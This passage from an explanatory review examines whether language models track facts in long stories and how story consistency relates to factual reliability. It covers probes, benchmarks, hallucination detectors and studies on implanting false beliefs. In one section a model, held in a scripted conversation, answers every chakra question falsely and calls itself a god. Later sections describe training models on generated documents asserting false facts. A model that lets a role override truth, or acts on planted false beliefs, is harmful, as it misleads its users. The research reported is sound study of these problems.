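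The first test measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token and is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. All six models had a higher average perplexity on the critical sentence when it clashed with the story. Linear probes on the activations at the end of that sentence distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

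The models' own judgements were much worse. The researchers asked each model to rate the stories' coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was best at telling the stories apart, with average ratings of 6.47 for the coherent ones and 4.61 for the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B's averages were 6.63 and 6.61. Asking for a true-or-false answer on whether a story was coherent didn't help. The two reasoning models sometimes objected to harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

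The drop between the critical sentence and the end of the story could mean that the models lost the information, but de Langis and colleagues point out that the information may remain at the earlier sentence, where the model can still look it up. This would fit the finding that models gather facts when they need them. A question about Mary's diet might lead the model back to the conflict, whereas a general question about coherence doesn't indicate where to look.

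The probes had an advantage over the ratings because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and applied them at exactly the right sentence. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned to recognize surprise instead of contradiction, and a plot twist is surprising too. Some of the high ratings are also defensible, since a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger has acted out of character but hasn't done anything impossible.

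The sample has only 50 stories, so an accuracy of 80% means 40 correct answers, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The comparison between types of conflict uses even less data, with 10 pairs in which an event doesn't suit the setting and 15 in which a character violates a trait.

de Langis and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to broken settings than to broken traits, perhaps because their training taught them about restaurants but not about Mary. The probes did generally do better on settings. The evidence from perplexity is doubtful, because the sentences about settings were harder to predict even in the coherent stories. Here are the averages for two of the models on the original 18 pairs, with the ratios calculated from them.

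| Model | Type of conflict | Perplexity, coherent | Perplexity, incoherent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Trait | 6.3 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| | Setting | 16.0 | 31.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Trait | 6.1 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| | Setting | 14.5 | 27.6 | 1.9 |

The absolute increase in perplexity is larger for settings than for traits, but perplexity is an exponential measure, so ratios are the better comparison. By ratio, settings had the larger effect in four of the six models and traits in the other two.

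It is also unclear whether people differ from the models here. The researchers found that people took about the same time to read the critical sentence in both types of story, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. But sensitivity to a contradiction is the extra time a reader needs when the sentence contradicts the story, and the researchers didn't test whether this extra time differed between the two types.

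### Memory and inference in long stories

When a model wrongly answers a question about a long story, it may have failed to find the relevant passage or to draw the right conclusion from it. Fiction.liveBench, a test based on stories from the writing site Fiction.live, helps separate these causes. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, each in several lengths, with the key details kept in the shorter versions. The questions require understanding what characters think, the order of events and what the text only implies.

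For the lighthouse story, a question might be why Tomas asks Ines for the key on day 7. He didn't see her drop it, so he thinks she still has it. If a model gets this wrong even in a one-page version, something other than the story's length caused the error, but if it gets only the full version wrong, the extra text did.

Suppose a model answers 33 of 36 questions correctly at the shortest length and 27 at full length. The three failures at the shortest length are not due to the extra text, which causes a net loss of six questions. Each question is worth 2.8 percentage points, so a difference of one or two questions between lengths, or between models, could easily be chance.

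The extra text can lower the score by making the clues hard to find or by distracting the model after it has found them. To tell which, an evaluator could repeat the relevant passages just before the question in the full version. If the score recovers, the model was having trouble finding the clues.

Even a perfect score at full length wouldn't show that the model keeps a running record, because each question identifies the fact to look for. When Ines reaches the lamp room door in the next chapter, the model writing it has to look up the key's location without being prompted or already have it ready.

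### What a consistent or inconsistent story can show

GPT-5's stories in ConStory-Bench had very few detected errors, possibly because the model updates a record as it writes, looks back at earlier text at the right moments, or writes stories that offer few chances for a contradiction. The original box task shows the need for caution, because the removal tag gives the right answer there for a reason that doesn't hold in other cases.

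A contradiction doesn't prove that the model has no record of the fact. Narrators in NCP-Bench contradicted facts in their own prompts, and models in CHARM crossed knowledge boundaries they had identified. In both cases the information was available, but the output didn't follow it.

Models can also contradict a story by chance, because they usually choose each token at random according to its probability. If a model gives a contradictory continuation a probability of 1% at each of 100 points where a premise matters, it will contradict itself at least once in about 63% of stories, even though it strongly favours a consistent continuation at every point.

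Generating the same scene many times would help distinguish these cases. Suppose an evaluator stops the story just before Ines reaches the door and has the model continue it 100 times. If she gets in without a key in two of the continuations, the model probably has the information and occasionally samples a token that leads to a contradiction. If she gets in without a key every time, the model has lost the fact or isn't using it. The evaluator could then tell which by asking the model, in separate copies of the story, where the key is.

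Later chapters are less useful for this purpose because the text available to the model then includes its own error. The model may keep the key in Ines's pocket for the rest of the book, which would look like a stable but mistaken internal record even if the model had none.

### An argument from long novels

*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that failures in AI-written novels point to limits that larger models may not overcome. To the author, cities in these novels seem to exist only while the protagonist is there, and a supporting character who returns after forty chapters seems like a second sample from the same description rather than the same person, older and changed. The author suggests that human writers draw on an "experiential ground" of people they have known and institutions they have lived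 under, while a model learns only from finished texts.

The essay's evidence is mainly the author's own reading, along with research on related questions, and the author invites objections. The observation about returning characters is specific enough to test. An evaluator could record what happens to a character off the page, such as a broken arm or a death in the family, and count how often such events affect the character's next appearance.

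These failures are much weaker evidence of a lasting limit. A lack of lived experience doesn't explain why a model would forget where a key is. No novelist has lived on an island where iron floats, and Conan Doyle had plenty of experience of the world but was still inconsistent about where Watson was wounded. Keeping to an invented premise depends on remembering it and working out what follows, and a ledger can help with both.

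One of the essay's own sources also suggests a less permanent cause. Research on a system called LongWriter found that many models struggled to write more than about 2,000 words, mainly because their training included few long outputs. LongWriter-Zero, which was trained for long texts, averaged over 13,000 words per story in ConStory-Bench.

The author anticipates part of this reply, granting that external records can help locally but doubting that the model can do the same work unaided. Whether it can is a reasonable question about models, but it matters less to readers, who see only the finished novel. The author also names the most direct counterargument, that a rich enough body of text could substitute for experience. The Othello experiment gives this some support, since a model recovered the board from lists of moves alone, although a society is much harder to reconstruct than a board.

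*AutoFiction*, a platform with 41 AI-generated books, could help test the essay's claims because it collects readers' comments on individual chapters and paragraphs. If the limit is lasting, complaints about forgotten histories and empty worlds should be about as common in books by newer models as in books by older ones. The comparison would need books of similar length. It would also need some human-written books that readers believe may be AI-written, since people may look harder for faults when they know a model wrote the book.

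### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could interfere with a model while it reads to test whether it keeps a running record of the story's facts or looks them up on demand. The table gives three experiments for the lighthouse story. In each, Ines loses the key, and then a page about the weather follows with no mention of the key.

| Experiment | Result if the model keeps a running record | Result if it looks facts up when needed |
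|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from drawing on the passage about the loss once it has read the page about the weather | It still knows the key is gone | It writes as if Ines had the key, or guesses |
| Replace the activations for the weather page with those from a story in which she kept the key | She unlocks the door, and later scenes assume she has the key | The door stays locked |
| Say only that she emptied her pockets into the sea, and probe for the key's location during the weather page | The probe finds the key in the sea | The probe finds it there only after a question or scene makes the key relevant |

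Blocking any passage might disturb the model, so the experiment in the first row needs a control in which researchers block an equally long but irrelevant passage and compare the results. In the second experiment, they should check that unrelated facts, such as the colour of Tomas's scarf, stay the same. If those facts change too, the replacement may have made the model confuse the two stories in general. In the third, they should also give the same probe the raw word vectors, as Liu did, to check that the probe isn't doing the tracking itself.

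The tests should include recent open models that do the task well, both with and without written reasoning. If a strong model fails the experiment in the first row without reasoning but passes when it can write notes before the block, its record is in the notes.

Researchers could use stories about floating iron to separate contradiction from surprise, which the stories about Mary and Tim can't do. They could train a probe on ordinary contradictions, then test it on two stories, one where iron floats and one where it sinks. In each, an iron anchor falls into the sea and either floats or sinks. If the probe flags the sinking anchor only where iron floats, and the floating anchor only where iron sinks, it is detecting a conflict with the story. If it flags the floating anchor in both stories, it is detecting what would be surprising in the real world.

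## What story consistency says about factual reliability

Factual reliability is how often a model's statements about the real world are true. A story-consistency score is at best a weak indirect measure of it, because consistency and truth are only loosely related. There may be some link, since a model that notices conflicts between invented facts could also notice conflicts between real ones.

Contradictions in a factual article are strong evidence of error, but consistency is only weak evidence that the article is true. Suppose a model writes an encyclopedia article about a real lighthouse. If the article dates the tower to 1887 in one paragraph and to 1891 in another, a reader can tell that at least one date is wrong without looking anything up. If it says 1891 both times, it is still wrong if the tower dates from 1887. An article with three separate contradictions contains at least three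 false statements, but an article with none can still be false throughout.

A contradiction in a story doesn't show that the model has said something false about the real world. If the key to the lamp room is on the sea floor in one passage and Ines unlocks the door with it in another, neither passage describes a real lighthouse. A story consistency score can be informative about factual accuracy only if the two depend on some of the same abilities.

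### Asking the same question several times

Consistency is more informative when it is measured across several separate answers to the same question. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it has not. Two methods from 2023 use this idea to detect hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called SelfCheckGPT, in which the model first gives its most probable answer and then several randomly sampled ones. The method checks each sentence of the main answer against the samples, for example with an entailment classifier. Sentences that the samples contradict get a high hallucination score.

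The other is semantic entropy. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "1887" and "the tower dates from 1887" count as the same answer. It then calculates entropy from each group's share of the answers instead of from token probabilities. If six of ten answers are 1887, three are 1891 and one is 1902, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten are 1891, it is 0, whether or not 1891 is right.

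A made-up example shows how much repeating questions can help. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions, guesses among ten equally likely answers on 20, and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 10. If we ask each question once, about 72 answers are right. If we ask twice and keep only the questions where both answers agree, about 86% of those answers are right. Asking ten times removes nearly all the guesses and raises this to 87.5%, but further repetition doesn't help because the model repeats the 10 wrong answers as consistently as the ones it knows.

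### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They compared a model's main answer to each question with 15 randomly sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

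They then tested detectors on each type of error separately. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
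| The same, plus a probe on another model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected errors that the model repeated across samples. It can even do worse than guessing, because correct answers sometimes vary a little and these errors never do. The probe's lower score is more informative, because the probe doesn't compare samples. Self-consistent errors evidently also resemble correct answers more than other errors do in the model's internal states.

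A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the benefit may come from consulting a better model. When Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check answers by Qwen2.5-7B, they got the best results by ignoring the smaller model's probe. But even a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved detection of the 7B model's errors, so a second model can help even when it is smaller.

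Rewording the question can also expose an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models trivia questions in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. They counted an error as persistent if no version of the question corrected it. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of errors were persistent. When one instruction also allowed "I don't know", only 4% were, because the model expressed uncertainty at least once in most of the other cases.

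The remaining persistent errors were hard to catch. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. Results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. When answering "I don't know" was not an option, the detectors missed about 35% of both types. One reason may be that a persistent error in this study need not be the same wrong answer each time, so comparing samples can still expose it.

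Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", but researchers who study semantic entropy use that word for arbitrary wrong answers, which tend to change from sample to sample. The two groups' results about "confabulation" therefore aren't comparable.

Newer detectors combine several signals. *BEACON* (2026) uses 31 features, including semantic entropy and how stable answers are when the question is reworded. On its own benchmark, its best run scored 0.825 on the same scale as the table above, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. But an overall score doesn't measure how many repeated errors a detector catches.

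### Agreement within one text

A story-consistency score measures agreement within one text, which is weaker evidence of factual reliability than agreement between separate answers. If an article dates a tower to 1891 and later mentions its centenary in 1991, the dates agree, but the model may have calculated the second from the first. In separate answers, it has to produce the date each time without an earlier answer to work from.

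One error in a text can also lead to others. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in models' long answers against the web. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. For the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult topics could cause unsupported claims to cluster, but the effect remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

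Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. Yet the later claims were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti argues that a model's uncertainty rises when it first makes something up but soon falls, because the invention is now part of the text it is continuing. A long factual answer can therefore become more consistent as it becomes less accurate.

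The paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable goes too far. On one set of questions, the estimated error rate of Qwen3-0.6B rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 11% to about 28%. The larger model's error rate rose more in relative terms, but the model was still much more accurate at the end.

Comparing samples also doesn't work for most invented facts. If a model writes the lighthouse story ten times, Ines may have grey eyes in six versions and brown in four, and each version can still be consistent with itself. Only facts that the prompt establishes, such as floating iron, should be the same in all ten.

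### Roles that reverse a model's answers

A model can also stay consistent with a role by giving false answers about the real world. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the model's activations when it does this. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They began with yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. The probe defines a direction in the activations, and an answer's position along it gives a factuality score, φ. For a set of questions, they calculated

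margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

A positive margin means that the true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

The first version of this direction was flawed because the margin became negative when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers. The probe might have learned which answer suited the conversation rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, so that it had to learn a distinction that held in both.

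They then gave the model two ready-made conversations as though it had taken part in them. One was about whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's answers changed too:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
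|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, so 0% on chakras means the model was answering in line with the conversation. The chakra conversation also made the model much worse at basic questions about itself, such as whether it is a large language model. The percentages for chakras could come from as few as nine questions, so their exact size matters less than the reversal. The labels for consciousness are debatable, since philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have experiences.

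Science-fiction stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in what the model knows or "believes". In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin for questions about consciousness switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies, and the margin moved part of the way back. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that models answer less accurately when they play a historical figure.

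The researchers acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts and didn't establish what causes the changes. Because they measured activations after the answer, they also couldn't verify that the factuality direction influences what the model says. The stories and conversations differed in content as well as framing, which weakens the comparison between them. A better test would use the same content for both. The model would play Ines and insist that iron floats in one version, and write a story in which she insists on it in the other. The evaluator would then ask, outside the fiction, whether iron floats in real water.

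These results are a particular problem for anyone who judges a model's reliability by its consistency. A model that never broke character in the chakra conversation would get a perfect consistency score even though it answered every question about chakras wrongly.

### Hallucination as storytelling

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that when a model lacks information, it fills the gap much as people do, with a coherent and plausible story. On this view, the ability that produces good fiction also produces some hallucinations, so a high story score would not show that a model is factually reliable.

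They trained a classifier to rate how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. Hallucinated responses scored higher than truthful ones in all three:

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

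The evidence is weakest for text written by models, which matters most here. People wrote FaithDial's responses, so they can't show how a model fills gaps. In HaluEval, where a model wrote the hallucinations, the difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like responses tended to be more coherent, but how story-like a response was hardly helped to predict its coherence. They don't claim that storytelling causes coherence.

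Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested the idea more directly by disabling parts of models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, to find the features most active on story-like text. They switched these off in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with switching off the same number of random features. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

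| Test | What the model must do | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (English) | Choose a story's sensible ending | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer the truth to a common misconception | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | Prefer a response that the source supports | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
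| BEGIN | Prefer a response that the source supports | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

Of the last three scores, only TruthfulQA improved, and only slightly, although all three should have risen if hallucination were mainly storytelling. Liu and colleagues point out that the three tests cover different kinds of falsehood, and that the experiment measured which ready-made response a model assigned a higher probability, not what it would write itself. The storytelling account may therefore be right about some hallucinations, but this experiment gives it little support.

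The experiment is also useful because it tests stories and facts on the same models. Switching off the features clearly damaged story completion but had small and mixed effects on factual answers, so the two abilities seem to be partly separate. But choosing the ending of a four-sentence story is very different from tracking a key over 10,000 words, and both models are small and old.

### Whether invented facts carry over

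A model that has written a story in which iron floats could later state that iron floats in the real world. This could happen within the same conversation, or because stories become part of a model's training data.

The risk within a conversation seems fairly small if the model has already learned the correct fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave models false facts in their standing instructions, such as that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one test, Qwen3-8B without special training went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of all responses did so without attributing the fact to the prompt. When the model processed text asserting the fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were also easier to read from its activations than when its instructions contained no false fact.

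This is compatible with the results on chakras, because a one-line instruction differs from a long conversation in which the model has apparently been making false claims itself. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Believe It or Not* that a persuasive prompt could make Llama 3.3 70B use a false fact in its work, but that the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it.

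Training can have a more lasting effect. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true. Labelling every document as false reduced the model's acceptance of absurd claims, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Training on a story labelled as fiction may therefore do less harm if the story describes an island where iron floats than if it gives a real lighthouse a believable but wrong date.

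Labelling the facts as false worked much better when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations whose instructions also told it to pretend the facts were true. After training, when those instructions were absent, the model no longer accepted the facts. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it says when it is being truthful. This is plausible and fits the role-play reading of the chakra results, but the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the model.

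Training on openly invented material has given milder results. In *FictionalQA* (2025), training on fictional documents made models better at answering questions about the fiction but not at real trivia, and some of the stronger models became slightly worse at the trivia. That decline may have come from further training on a narrow set of texts, which can weaken other abilities, rather than from confusion about the real world.

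Heavy training on a single false fact can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and a made-up substance called orrenite, were real or fictional. Models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact got worse at this. A model trained on documents about many facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, kept most of its ability to tell them apart. Few invented facts will appear in thousands of documents that present them as true, so these experiments don't show that this usually happens.

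### What an evaluator can infer from a story score

The most direct way to test whether a story score predicts factual reliability is to run a long-story test and a factual test on the same models. A simple correlation could still mislead, because larger and newer models tend to do better on both. Comparing published rankings from separate tests would have the same problem and could only give a rough illustration. The evaluator should compare models of similar general ability, and needs a fair number of them. With 21 systems, as in the main results of ConStory-Bench, any correlation between about −0.43 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance.

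How well story consistency indicates factual reliability also depends on the kind of premise. If a story is set on an island where iron floats, a model that writes that the anchor sinks loses points for using stored knowledge that is correct in the real world. A score based mainly on such premises could even favour models that disregard real facts too easily. Premises such as who carries the key don't have this problem because they don't contradict real facts.

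| Result on the story test | What it suggests about factual writing | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Few contradictions in long stories | Long articles by the model may contradict themselves less | That the articles are true |
| Many contradictions in long stories | Its articles and reports need checks for internal conflicts | That its short answers are wrong |
| Frequent conflicts with facts in the prompt | Its summaries may also depart from their sources | That it lacks knowledge of the subject |
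| A character that never breaks under pressure | The role may also override the truth | That the model would give the same answers outside the role |

A story-consistency score is probably most useful for tasks where the right answer depends on a supplied text, such as summarizing a contract. Keeping to a contract's definitions resembles keeping to a story's premises, although an evaluator would still need to test this on real contracts. Answers about the world outside the text need checking against independent sources, however consistent the model's stories are.
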